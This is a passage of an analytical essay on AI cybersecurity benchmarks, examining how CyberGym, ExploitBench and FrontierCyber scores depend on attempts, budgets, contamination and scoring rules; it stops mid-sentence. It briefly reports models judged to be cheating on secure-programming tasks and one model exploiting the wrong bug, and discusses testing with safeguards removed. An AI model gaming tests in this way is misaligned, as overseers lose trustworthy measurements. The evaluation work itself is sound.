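A risk assessor judging what harm a model could do needs its score without safeguards, because an attacker might find a way around them. OpenAI's guidance on outside evaluations, *Trustworthy third party evaluations*, lists refusals among the problems that can obscure the behaviour under test. A low score caused by refusals would be falsely reassuring. AISI disabled the safeguards for its Zero Energy tests and warned that the results don't reflect public use. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol, also tested without its cyber safeguards, solved 19 of 197 challenges in the company's FrontierCyber suite.

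The assessor also needs to know how well the safeguards work. Two models with the same ExploitGym score could pose very different risks if anyone can bypass one model's safeguards in an hour and nobody has bypassed the other's. Neither OpenAI's table nor BB Arena's refusal count measures how hard the safeguards are to bypass.

A defender choosing a product needs a score for the version their organisation can get, on the work they want it to do. For a team testing its own website, BB Arena is more relevant than ExploitGym. A team that mainly wants to find and fix vulnerabilities could start with the Cyber Index that Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in September, which combines three benchmarks of those skills. Security teams can also apply to Anthropic and OpenAI for fewer restrictions, and those that are approved need scores for the less restricted version.

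Cost may matter more to the defender than a small difference in rank. On BB Arena, Opus 5 cost $923 to run and Sol cost $194, or about $42 and $16 per solved lab. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved one lab fewer than Opus 5 and cost $33 in total.

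## CyberGym: what first place means near the ceiling

In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol's CyberGym score of 84.5% ranked joint second in an aggregator's table but ninth in one from the security company TrendAI. TrendAI's table included many systems that combine AI models with other security tools. Such systems have since pushed the top score to 99.4%. At that level, first place is weak evidence about which AI model is best.

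### Reproducing a known bug

CyberGym's designers, Wang and colleagues, took their 1,507 vulnerabilities from OSS-Fuzz, the Google service that Anthropic's private test is also based on. All of them became public between January 2017 and April 2025, and developers have already fixed them. The main task has four steps:

1. The model receives the program's source code from before the fix, typically more than 1,000 files, and a description of the flaw. The description is typically 24 words long and gives the flaw's approximate location, type and cause.
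2. The model writes an input that is meant to trigger the flaw.
3. It tries the input on a working copy of the old program, sees what happens and revises the input.
4. The grader runs the input on both the old version and the fixed one. Both contain sanitizers, which are checks that stop a program when it misuses memory. The model passes if the old version crashes and the fixed one does not.

The fixed version is needed because large programs have many bugs. An input that crashes both versions has probably triggered a different bug from the one described.

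The benchmark has four levels, which differ in how much the model is told:

| Level | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| 0 | the old code |
| 1 | the old code and a description of the flaw |
| 2 | the same, plus a record of where the program crashed |
| 3 | the same, plus the patch and the fixed code |

Most published scores are for Level 1, which Wang and colleagues made their main task and use to rank entries on their leaderboard. Level 1 also matches a common situation, since public vulnerability reports often describe a flaw without including a proof of concept. Level 0 is much harder. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.4% of the bugs at Level 1 and 3.5% at Level 0.

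A Level 1 score therefore measures how well a model reproduces a bug that someone else has found. Press coverage often blurs the difference between reproducing a bug and discovering one. For example, a headline on the Chinese financial news site 中金在线, *刷新世界记录！360图龙锋以99.4%漏洞挖掘成功率登顶CyberGym* (2026), presents the 99.4% as a success rate for discovering vulnerabilities.

### From 17.9% to 99.4%

| Date | Entry | Score |
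|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.9% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 83.1% |
| 8 August 2026 | Sangfor's system | 93.2% |
| 26 August 2026 | TrendAI's system | 97% |
| 11 September 2026 | Ant Group's system | 98.5% |
| 30 October 2026 | 360's system | 99.4% |

The August dates come from Trend Micro's *TrendAI™ Ranks First on CyberGym Agentic AI Security Benchmark* (2026), and the September result comes from 钛媒体's *蚂蚁集团AI安全实验室登顶CyberGym榜单，漏洞验证成功率98.5%*. Another security company, NSFOCUS, announced that it ranked first with 95.02%. The lead on CyberGym changed hands several times within three months, so a claim to first place needs a date.

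The first two scores in the table come from the full set of tasks. An online guide, Tech Jacks Solutions' *CyberGym Benchmark*, attributes the 17.9% to a random subset of 300 tasks that Wang and colleagues provide for cheaper testing. But a single run on 300 tasks can't score 17.9%, because 53 successes would give 17.7% and 54 would give 18.0%.

GPT-5 with extended reasoning had the highest score at launch, solving 66 of the subset's 300 tasks (22.0%). That score has a standard error of 2.4 points, compared with 1.0 for Sonnet 4's score on the full set, so the 4.1-point gap between the two scores is weak evidence that GPT-5 was better.

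The testers also changed between the first two rows. Wang and colleagues ran Sonnet 4 without extended reasoning, in a public harness called OpenHands, with at most 100 steps per task. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview itself, in its own harness. The new conditions may explain some of the 65-point rise, but probably not most of it, since companies have reported harness effects closer to 15 points on CyberGym.

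### Models and systems in one ranking

Mythos Preview is a single model, while TrendAI's entry, described in its *Ranked First on CyberGym*, uses seven models from four companies. The main one, Claude Opus 4.6, accounts for about 31% of the solved tasks. Another 30% were solved without an AI model, because the system first tries cheap conventional methods, such as feeding the program many random variations of an input, and uses a model only if these fail.

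TrendAI's lead of more than 12 points over Sol and Mythos 5 therefore doesn't show that it has a better model, and TrendAI doesn't claim to have one. It argues that good engineering matters more than the choice of model, and estimates that a better model adds a few points while a better system adds 50.

There is good evidence for a smaller effect. Tencent (2026) scored 84.0% with a system built on GLM-5.1, a Chinese open-weight model whose developer had reported 68.7% using Claude Code, a general coding harness. A team at Fudan University scored 91.2% using only DeepSeek V4 Flash, 14.5 points above DeepSeek's own result, according to the Chinese science news site 科学网's *复旦“白泽”跻身CyberGym榜单全球第二*. Different organisations ran the two tests in each case, so the comparisons are not fully controlled, but the similar gains suggest that a specialised system can add about 15 points.

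The 50 points are harder to support. In 2025, Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 in four different harnesses and got similar scores from all of them. When they kept the harness fixed and changed the model, scores ranged from 2% or less to 17.9%.

Replacing GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3 in NSFOCUS's system reduced the failures from 96 to 75, or by more than a fifth. The score rose by only 1.39 points, but the system had already solved 93.63% of the tasks and had little left to gain. The small rise is therefore weaker support for TrendAI than it might seem.

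TrendAI also argues that a system needs several models, because different models solve different tasks. They did at launch, when the best of the eleven models in the main comparison solved 17.9% of the tasks and all eleven between them solved 27.2%. But the benefit of combining models must shrink as individual scores rise. TrendAI is wrong that every top competitor uses several models, since the Fudan system, third in TrendAI's own table, uses one. Fudan's full run cost less than 5,000 yuan (about $700) in model fees, while TrendAI spent about $6,000 during development.

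Mixing models and systems can also produce two leaders at once. In late September, 快科技's *中国模型首登CyberGym榜首！阿里自研AI安全模型实现“小强”突破* (2026) reported that XekRung-27B, a small security model from Alibaba, had topped CyberGym with 88.9%. Ant Group's system had scored 98.5% two weeks earlier. Both claims make sense only if models and systems are ranked separately.

### Repeated attempts and stored solutions

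The official leaderboard lists the number of trials for each entry and counts a task as solved if any trial succeeds. The score for an entry with several trials is therefore pass@k, which gives it an advantage over an entry with one trial.

That advantage can be large. Suppose a model fails 15.5% of the tasks on its first attempt, as Sol did, and each further attempt has a 30% chance of solving each of those tasks. After five more attempts, the share still unsolved would be

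15.5% × 0.7⁵ ≈ 2.6%,

so the score would rise from 84.5% to about 97% with no change to the model. In practice some tasks would resist every attempt, and the gain would be smaller.

TrendAI's 97% score may include this kind of effect. The company describes 60 rounds of development and a store of more than 15,500 inputs that worked on earlier bugs, covering over 180 projects, while CyberGym has 188. The system can use what it learns from one task on later tasks in the same project. If successes accumulated over the 60 rounds, the score is closer to a best-of-many result than to pass@1.

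This kind of memory is useful in a product that repeatedly checks the same software, but it makes the score a poor guide to how the system would do on unfamiliar software. A fairer test of that would use projects that are not in the store.

NSFOCUS describes an outside check in which a server accepts one final input per task and runs a hidden test of it on both versions of the program. The test confirms that the input works, but it doesn't show how many attempts the system made first or what stored knowledge it used.

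Many model scores have even less confirmation. In June, the website LLM Stats listed CyberGym scores for seven models, all self-reported. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a technical report on a family of security models, handles this problem well in its comparison on the full set. It labels the closed models' scores as developer-reported and runs the open models in one common harness. Its comparisons among open models are therefore more reliable than those between open and closed ones.

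### The gap between Sol and Mythos 5

Sol's 84.5% and Mythos 5's 83.8% are 0.7 points apart, or about 11 tasks out of 1,507. If the two runs were independent, the standard error of the gap would be

√(0.845 × 0.155/1507 + 0.838 × 0.162/1507) ≈ 0.013, or 1.3 points.

The gap is about half a standard error, so it is not evidence that Sol is better. The true standard error may be larger, because more than a third of the tasks come from ten projects.

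Per-task results would allow a more precise paired test, which counts only the tasks where the models disagree. If they disagreed on 100 tasks, the standard error would fall to about 0.7 points, and Sol's lead would still be only about one standard error.

For Sol's lead to be statistically significant, the models would have to disagree on no more than about 25 tasks, with Sol solving 18 of them and Mythos 5 the other seven. Each model failed roughly 240 tasks, so they would have to fail almost exactly the same ones. That seems unlikely for models from two different companies. The full results would probably show no significant difference between Sol and Mythos 5 on CyberGym, but neither company has published them.

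### Epoch AI's 95% cap

Epoch AI judged that about 5% of the descriptions, or about 75 tasks, are too vague to identify the intended bug, so it treated 95% as the maximum score. The designers' own check gives a similar figure. They used GPT-4.1 to filter out poor descriptions, and people who reviewed 300 tasks found the filter 96% precise. If the other 4% have poor descriptions, there are about 60 in the full set.

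NSFOCUS's 1,432 solved tasks are almost exactly at Epoch AI's cap, and the systems from TrendAI, Ant Group and 360 scored above it, so the cap is clearly not a hard limit. The 360 system's score of 99.4% leaves nine failures, which means it must have passed at least 66 of the 75 tasks that the cap rules out.

A system may still solve a task with a vague description if it can try many inputs and find several crashes, one of which happens to be the intended bug. Its model or stored examples may also include the solution, since the tasks and the OSS-Fuzz data behind them are public. Finally, the designers may have repaired some tasks, as they did in 18 cases where the official patch was incomplete, so a correct input could still crash the "fixed" version and count as a failure.

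It is hard to tell how much contamination contributes. In 2025, Wang and colleagues compared how often four models solved bugs disclosed before and after each model's training data ended, and found no significant difference for any of them. The test was not very sensitive. GPT-4.1 solved 9.7% of the earlier bugs and 5.6% of the later ones, but with only 142 later bugs, that gap was not significant. The test probably can't be repeated on the newest models, because their training data likely extends past even the latest CyberGym bugs.

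Epoch AI suspected that its cap was too high. The instructions don't make it very clear that the model must trigger the bug described. Anthropic reported that frontier models could crash the program in at least 95% of tasks when any crash counted. Some of Sol's and Mythos 5's failures may therefore be crashes caused by the wrong bug.

These two observations are compatible. The practical maximum may well be below 95% for a single model given the standard instructions and one attempt, but a company that knows the scoring rule can design a system that avoids the wrong bugs and gets close to 100%. Scores above 95% are evidence that most of the "impossible" tasks have a passing answer, but not that a model could be expected to find that answer from the description.

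The security company depthfirst reached a similar view from its own research. Its *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* lists failures that had little to do with skill: harness limits, mismatched crash records, inputs that triggered a different bug, and descriptions that disagreed with the patch. It concludes that the difference between 90% and 95% may mostly reflect tuning to the benchmark. The company has built internal tests and plans to publish more about them, so it has some interest in the field moving on from CyberGym, but Epoch AI's findings suggest the same conclusion.

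The 0.9-point gap between 360 and Ant Group is about 2.4 standard errors, because the standard error becomes very small near 100%. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain 360's lead. But the lead is about 14 tasks, and it could come from extra attempts, stored solutions or luck with vague descriptions as easily as from better security work. More tasks or runs would not show which of these caused it.

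### What CyberGym can still measure

CyberGym still separates weaker models. In Anthropic's own runs, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 65%, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. That gap is almost eight standard errors, and both scores are far below any plausible ceiling. A developer training a small open model can learn a lot from CyberGym, even though the best systems no longer differ much on it.

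The work on CyberGym also uncovered 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software. During the original tests, 759 inputs crashed the patched version of a program, which counted as a failure, but 35 of them also crashed the latest version. After removing duplicates, the researchers confirmed nine new bugs. They found another 25 by running GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on the current code of 431 projects, without giving the models a description of any flaw.

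GPT-5 found 22 of those 25 bugs and GPT-4.1 found seven, with four in common. Because GPT-5 had also done better on CyberGym, Wang and colleagues concluded that the benchmark is a reliable guide to real-world ability. Two models are too few to establish that, and both scored far below the ceiling at the time. The result supports using CyberGym to compare models with low or middling scores.

For the strongest models, depthfirst recommends tests that cover finding unknown bugs, fixing them and avoiding false alarms. CyberGym-E2E, from the same research group, covers the first two. Testers could also run current models at Level 0, which uses the same 1,507 bugs without the descriptions. That would remove the problem of vague descriptions, but they would have to decide whether finding a different real bug should count as a success.

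## GPT-6 Astra on old and new vulnerabilities

The bugs on ExploitBench are public, like those on CyberGym, so a model may have read about them during training. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company was concerned about contamination, so it built a second version from 20 newer V8 vulnerabilities, dating from June to August 2026. Both models scored much lower on this version, and Astra's lead looked much larger.

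| Test | Astra | Sol | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ExploitBench | 100% | 78.5% | 1.3 | 21.5 points |
| June–August 2026 version | 39.0% | 5.5% | 7.1 | 33.5 points |
| The same, with looser limits for Sol | 39.0% | 11.5% | 3.4 | 27.5 points |

Some of the change in the ratio comes from the 100% limit on scores. Sol scored 78.5% on the original test, so no model could score more than about 1.3 times as high. Astra's lead grew by 6 or 12 percentage points, depending on which of Sol's two scores is used.

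### The 300-turn limit

Sol's 5.5% comes from runs with ExploitBench's usual limit of 300 turns. In a footnote to its launch post, OpenAI calls the score an artefact of that limit, which customers using the model at maximum effort would not face. Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. The limit therefore cut Sol's score by about half, and using the higher score lowers the ratio from 7.1 to 3.4.

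OpenAI's table has 5.5%, but the copy in noze's *GPT-6 Astra: has the AGI era really begun?*, on a company blog, has 11.5%. Someone who quotes only one table could report either ratio in good faith.

Even 3.4 may not be a fair ratio, because OpenAI gives no score for Astra without the limit. Astra used far fewer output tokens than Sol, so it probably hit the limit less often. But if Astra hit the limit at all, it might also have scored higher without it.

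The ratio is also imprecise because the test had only 20 vulnerabilities. If Sol had reliably exploited one more, its score would have been 16.5% and the ratio 2.4. Astra's lead is more certain than the ratio, because the standard error of the 27.5-point gap is at most about 13 points, which makes the gap at least two standard errors.

OpenAI also warns that some of the 20 vulnerabilities may not allow a full exploit under the test's conditions. This could explain part of the drop in scores, but not the change in the ratio of Astra's score to Sol's. If five of the 20 were impossible to exploit fully, Astra's score on the other 15 would be 52% and Sol's would be about 15%, and the ratio would still be 3.4.

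### Best of five against an average

The two versions also count success differently. The original test takes the best of five attempts and gives partial credit. The September scoring rule in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives full credit for a bug if any attempt produces a full exploit. Astra's 100% therefore means it exploited each of the 41 bugs at least once in five attempts, while Sol's 78.5% includes partial credit.

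(OpenAI did publish a reason for Sol's rise from 73.5% in July to 78.5% in September, though in the system card and not beside the table. It had changed the scoring rule slightly and updated its test software, which raised scores a little overall. For ExploitGym, where Sol's score fell, OpenAI had moved to a version that keeps the model offline and stops it from installing software. That may have made the test harder.)

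OpenAI reports the rate of full exploits on the new version, with no partial credit. The rate seems to be an average over many attempts, since a single attempt at each of 20 bugs could produce only multiples of 5%. The published figures fit ten attempts per bug, or 200 in all, with 78 successes for Astra and 23 for Sol under the looser limits.

This difference could matter a great deal. Suppose Astra had the same 39% chance on every bug. The probability that at least one of five attempts succeeds would then be

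1 − 0.61⁵ ≈ 92%,

and for Sol, with an 11.5% chance, it would be about 46%. Astra's score would be close to its old 100%, and its lead would be a ratio of only 2. At the other extreme, each model might always succeed on certain bugs and never on the rest, in which case best-of-five scoring would change nothing. The truth is probably somewhere in between. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the best-of-five results for the new bugs.

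### Contamination or greater difficulty

There is direct evidence that memory helped Astra at least once. On one of the original tasks, it failed to build an exploit from the 2023 bug it had been given. It then recalled a different V8 bug, from 2024, and used that to take control of the program. OpenAI concludes that the 100% score may be inflated. The example also shows a weakness in the scoring, because ExploitGym's judge would have rejected an exploit of the wrong bug.

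The same 2023 bug provides evidence that models can do more than recall. Mythos Preview built an unusually reliable exploit for it, using a plan that one of ExploitBench's designers had discussed privately and dismissed as too complex. According to Cheng and colleagues, no public information described this technique. During the test on the new bugs, Astra also found and used two vulnerabilities that nobody had known about.

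But the new version is also harder for reasons unrelated to memorization. It includes official Chrome releases for Linux, whereas the original uses the V8 engine without the rest of the browser. The original bugs came from a public tracker of V8 exploits, so people had probably already shown that many of them were exploitable. OpenAI chose the new bugs for their high severity, but a severe bug may not have a full exploit. Using the tracker also complicates the comparison because a bug with a published exploit is both easier to exploit and more likely to be in the training data.

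Astra's lead over Sol on other tests gives a rough idea of how much newness matters:

| Test | Material | Astra | Sol | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | public bugs | 42.4% | 30.3% | 1.4 |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | bugs from after Astra's training data ended | 39.0% | 11.5% | 3.4 |
| Sandbox Bench | previously unknown bugs, with one exception | 45.5% | 4.5% | 10 |
| SRE-Bench | private programs | 88.0% | 55.9% | 1.6 |

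Sandbox Bench is an internal OpenAI test with 22 challenges based on the kinds of software the company uses in its own systems. Astra solved ten and Sol solved one, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.004).

Astra scores around 40% on the first three tests, so they are about equally hard for it. Sol does much worse on the two with new bugs, as we would expect if it had relied more than Astra on familiar bugs. In that case, contamination would have hidden part of Astra's lead. However, ExploitGym also gives the model a working proof of concept and turns off standard defences, which may help a weaker model more. The lower ratio on SRE-Bench is not strong evidence against this explanation, because Sol's score there is high enough that the ratio cannot exceed 1.8.

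A drop like Astra's is not inevitable when the bugs are new. Cheng and colleagues tested Anthropic's models on 12 flaws in smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency), all reported after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 within eight attempts each, though the test is small and concerns a different kind of software.

Contamination and difficulty probably both contributed to the drop, but the published results don't show how much each contributed. The simplest way to learn more would be to run the 41 old bugs under the new conditions, with the same targets, limits and scoring. If Astra then scored 50% on them, the change in conditions would account for most of the drop. If it still scored close to 100%, differences between the old and new bugs would have to explain the drop.

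Separating the effect of memory from that of difficulty would take longer. Future models will have the summer's bugs in their training data. If one scored 80% on these 20 bugs but 45% on 20 newer ones chosen the same way, memory would be the likely reason for the gap. Testers can also read the records of successful runs and count those that relied on a recalled exploit.

Endor Labs' *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* describes that kind of check on the company's secure-programming tasks. Endor Labs' software flagged 16 of Astra's runs as possible cheating, but closer inspection confirmed none of them, compared with 17 confirmed for Fable 5.1 and 38 for Opus 5. Astra therefore doesn't seem unusually prone to reciting old fixes, although OpenAI's harness blocked some ways of looking them up. Recalling an old exploit and adapting it, as Astra did on ExploitBench, is harder to detect than copying a patch.

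### How much a larger budget reveals

Sol's score doubled when it hit fewer limits, and other models have shown similar gains. In a joint study published in March 2026, AISI and Irregular each ran some of their private cybersecurity tasks with much larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. They compared models released before November 2025 with models released that month.

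Both groups did better with larger token budgets, but the newer models gained more and kept improving for longer. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* estimates that recent models can make good use of 10 to 50 times the typical budget. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have counted them as failures.

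AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows how much the institute's time horizons (the length of task a model can reliably complete) depend on the budget:

| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |
| The strongest models at the time | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |

Progress also looks faster with the larger token budget. For models released over the preceding year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A small budget can therefore understate both a new model's ability and its lead over older ones.

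Older models had not necessarily reached their limits, though. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* found that all ten models tested on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, including OpenAI's o3 from April 2025, were still improving at 50 million tokens. The difference between generations was clearer on the range The Last Ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five models tested there, stopped improving within its budget of 100 million tokens, apparently because it lacked the skill to get further. Mythos Preview also levelled off, but after completing most of the steps.

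Despite these average gains, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the set. A benchmark with a different mix of tasks could therefore show less progress or even put an older model ahead.

### When two success curves cross

AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of points to the success rate. If two models gain at different speeds, their order can depend on where the tester stops. Suppose a model's score is

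score = score at 1 million tokens + gain per doubling × log₂(budget in millions).

Model A scores 30% at 1 million tokens and gains 4 points per doubling. Model B starts at 20% and gains 7.

| Budget | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 30% | 20% |
| 4 million | 38% | 34% |
| 16 million | 46% | 48% |
| 64 million | 54% | 62% |

The curves cross at about 10 million tokens. Testers with limits of 4 million and 64 million tokens would rank the models in opposite orders, and each ranking would be correct for its limit. Real curves eventually flatten, so two models' curves could even cross twice.

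AISI's researchers recommend publishing the whole curve and comparing models at matched budgets. That would prevent many misleading comparisons, but the tester still has to decide whether to match turns, tokens or money.

Astra and Sol do not seem to change places on ExploitGym. OpenAI says Astra's advantage there is largest for short runs, so a tighter token limit would probably have increased its lead.

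### Ranking models by cost

An attacker who can try many times may care less about the success rate than about the total bill. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes a measure for this:

expected cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes.

If a strong model costs $20 per attempt and succeeds half the time, each success costs $40 on average. A weaker model that costs $3 per attempt and succeeds 10% of the time costs an average of $30 per success. The weaker model therefore ranks second on success rate even though it has the lower cost per success.

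The cost per success also depends on the budget per attempt. AISI and Irregular found that it fell and then rose again as they increased the budget, and they suggest using the low point to choose a limit. The cost is high with a very small budget because almost every attempt fails, and it rises with a very large one because the tester pays for long runs that went wrong early and never recovered. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

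The best-known use of this argument concerns Mythos Preview. Ziegler (2026), in *Mythos for Offensive Security*, reports tests by XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing. On XBOW's web benchmark, Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Claude Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when both models could read the source code. It was also the most accurate model for a given number of output tokens. But Anthropic had said it would cost five times as much as an Opus model. After XBOW adjusted for estimated running costs, Mythos Preview was no longer the best, and running GPT-5.5 for longer was often the better choice.

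XBOW estimated the costs because Mythos Preview was not yet on general sale. The company also uses several models in its product, so it benefits from the conclusion that customers shouldn't rely on a single model. Still, its argument is sound for tasks that both models can do.

It is weaker for tasks that the cheaper model can hardly do at all. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* accepts that GPT-5.5 is comparable or better per dollar on most benchmarks, but points out that on ExploitBench, Mythos Preview reached the highest tier on 16 to 18 of the 41 bugs and GPT-5.5 on only one or two. Since Mythos Preview succeeded on at least eight times as many bugs, an attempt with it would, roughly, have to cost more than eight times as much before GPT-5.5 became the cheaper way to get such an exploit. More attempts would not help with bugs that GPT-5.5 never exploits.

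AISI's figures for open-weight models need the same care. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* gives the average cost per task for two pairs of models, counting only tasks that both models in the pair solved reliably:

| Closed model | Cost per task | Open-weight model | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about $15 | GLM-5.2 | about $6 |
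| Claude Opus 4.5 | about $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 |

DeepSeek V4-Pro was about 45 times cheaper than Opus 4.5 on this work. The comparison includes only tasks that both models solved, which makes the prices easy to compare but leaves out the harder tasks that only one model could solve. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones, so a buyer who needs to complete long attacks can't assume the same saving.

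Astra had a higher success rate than Sol, and Irregular estimated that each success also cost about a third as much, assuming the same price per token. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Astra. If that were more than about three times Sol's price, Sol would be cheaper per success, even though it ranks lower on nearly every test.

### Irregular's tests of Astra and Sol

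Irregular designed its FrontierCyber suite to avoid some of the problems with old bugs. According to Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, many of the remaining difficult tests rely on documented vulnerabilities and public write-ups. FrontierCyber instead gives the model current software or hardware and a goal, with no planted vulnerability and no hint about where to look. Some challenges still allow a model to use a known vulnerability, so the suite reduces contamination but does not rule it out.

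Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and Sol solved 34, a ratio of 2.5. The gap of 23 percentage points is more than five standard errors, even without a paired comparison. Irregular ran both models on the same version of the suite, which is important because the suite changes. In Irregular's earlier report, Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges. Comparing Astra's new score with that one would give a ratio of 3.9.

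| Predicted difficulty | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 63% | 14% |
| Medium | 30% | 15% |
| Hard | 39% | 17% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels don't closely match how hard the challenges were for these models. Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. Astra's lead is well established, but the labels aren't a sound basis for concluding that it improved mainly on easy work.

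Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts gave Astra a much larger budget, with up to 64 copies of the model working as subagents. After 29 hours, Astra had broken into a browser build that lacked some of the usual protections, and after another 12 hours it had adapted the attack to the official release. The larger budget may explain the different result, although the targets and harness may also have differed.

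Irregular's other two suites show how uneven the improvement was:

| Test | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 59% | 27% |
| Network attack simulation | 100% | 94% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 100% | 85% |
| Evasion | 52% | 51% |

The last three rows come from a set of 22 short challenges. Astra has a perfect score in two of the three areas, so its lead there might have been larger on harder tasks. The cap on scores can't explain the near-tie on evasion, where both models failed almost half the time. With so few challenges, the near-tie doesn't prove that the models are equally good at evasion. But it gives an organisation that mainly fears undetected intruders little reason to rank Astra above Sol on that skill, even though Astra is clearly better at finding and exploiting flaws.

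## An audit of eight cybersecurity question sets

Many of the reversals so far come from agent tests, where turn limits, token budgets and harnesses affect the result. Scores on question sets can also depend on the setup, even though the model only has to read a question and answer it, often with a single letter. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity question sets with 10 language models in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* and found that a single setting could change a model's score by more than 80 points.

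The audit covers 48,662 questions in 23 tasks. Most are multiple-choice questions about security, but in some tasks the model rates the severity of a vulnerability or names the group behind an attack. The audit includes ten models. Two, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are commercial. Four are general open-weight models: Gemma-4, Qwen3.6, Llama-3.3 and GPT-OSS. The other four are open-weight models with extra training in cybersecurity: Primus-Nemotron, Primus-Merged, Foundation-Sec and RedSage-Qwen3.

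### The five stages behind a score

Berriche and colleagues write the score of model m on benchmark b as

S_b(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D)))),

where each letter is a stage that works on the output of the one inside it:

| Stage | What the tester decides |
|---|---|
| D: data | which questions to ask and which answers are right |
| P: prompt | the instructions, worked examples and formatting |
| I: inference | how random the output is, how long it may be and what makes it stop |
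| E: extraction and scoring | how to find the answer in the output, what earns credit and how to treat unreadable answers |
| A: aggregation | how to combine the results into one number |

Benchmark designers often leave these decisions open. The audit splits the last four stages into nine settings, or 72 across the eight benchmarks. The documentation did not specify 36 of them and contradicted the released files on another eight. Two careful testers could therefore run the same benchmark differently and publish different scores.

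To measure the effect of a setting, the researchers changed it and kept the others fixed where they could. They applied each new extraction, scoring or aggregation rule to stored answers, so any difference came from the rule alone. To test a new prompt or inference setting, they had to generate new answers. When they could not isolate a setting, they compared the affected model with the median of the unaffected ones. That is weaker evidence, because the affected model might have scored lower anyway.

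### Three misleading scores

RedSage-Bench's software uses a stop sequence that cuts off a model's output at the first line break. This is harmless if the model answers with one letter. But Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning first, and the line break came before its answer, so it scored 0.0%. It scored 85.9% after a repair that removed the stop sequence and raised the output limit from 100 tokens to 2,048 so that the reasoning could finish. Removing the stop sequence alone might have recovered fewer points, because 100 tokens may be too few for the reasoning and the answer.

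SecEval allows five output tokens per answer. The researchers ran GPT-5.4 through Microsoft's Azure service, which rejects any limit below 16, so all 2,189 requests returned error messages instead of answers. The scoring software searched these messages for the letters A to D and occasionally found the right one, which gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%. Random guessing would have scored higher than 0.3%, so a careful reader might have noticed the problem.

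**A denominator.** One CTI-Bench task asks the model to match each of 1,000 vulnerabilities to a type in a standard catalogue. The released scoring rule ignores unreadable answers. Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers, and both were right:

- correct / readable = 2/2 = 100%
- correct / all questions = 2/1,000 = 0.2%

The 0.2% is a fairer account of that run but still a poor measure of what Gemma-4 knows, because much of the output was unusable text, such as a long string of repeated numbers. Under the audit's standard settings, Gemma-4 scored 70.9% on the same questions. It ranks first, last or fifth on this task, depending on which of the three scores the tester uses.

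### Large effects on a few models

These failures are extreme cases. Across the models affected by the choice of extraction rule, the median change in score was only 1.3 points, but the largest was 79.7. That was for Primus-Merged, which often gave the right letter and then kept writing. It scored 0.3% on RedSage-Bench when the whole output had to match the answer and 80.0% when only the beginning had to.

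A badly worded prompt can affect more than one model. CyberMetric's prompt asks for answers in the form "ANSWER: X", where X stands for a letter. Gemma-4 often copied the X, and Foundation-Sec returned nothing on 490 of 500 questions. Foundation-Sec scored 1.0% with this prompt and 85.2% under the standard settings.

Switching between two reasonable scoring methods can reverse the order of two models. A tester can have the model write its answer, or can pick the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. On RedSage-Bench, Qwen3.6 beats Gemma-4 by 85.9% to 45.7% with written answers, but Gemma-4 wins by 86.6% to 59.2% with probabilities.

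Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, also found that answer extraction usually matters little. They tested 68 models on pairs of functions, one vulnerable and one repaired, and asked about each function separately. Using an AI judge instead of a fixed rule to read the answers changed the median score by 0.1 points, although a few models' scores changed by more than 10 points.

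The choice of metric mattered much more. F1, a common metric, combines the share of vulnerable functions a model flags with the share of its flags that are right. A model that flags every function gets 0.67. GPT-5.2 flagged both functions in 82% of pairs and had the highest F1 of seven leading models, at 0.672. It got both functions right in only 11% of pairs, which put it fifth by that measure. A small model, Qwen3-8B, ranked sixth by F1 and second by pairs. The pair score is not ideal either, because coin flips would average 25% and beat 65 of the 68 models. Subtracting the pairs that a model gets exactly backwards corrects for this and puts Qwen3-8B fourth, just ahead of GPT-5.2.

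### Rankings under standard settings

Berriche and colleagues then ran all eight benchmarks in one harness with consistent settings, keeping the questions and answer keys. They compared the old and new rankings with Spearman's correlation,

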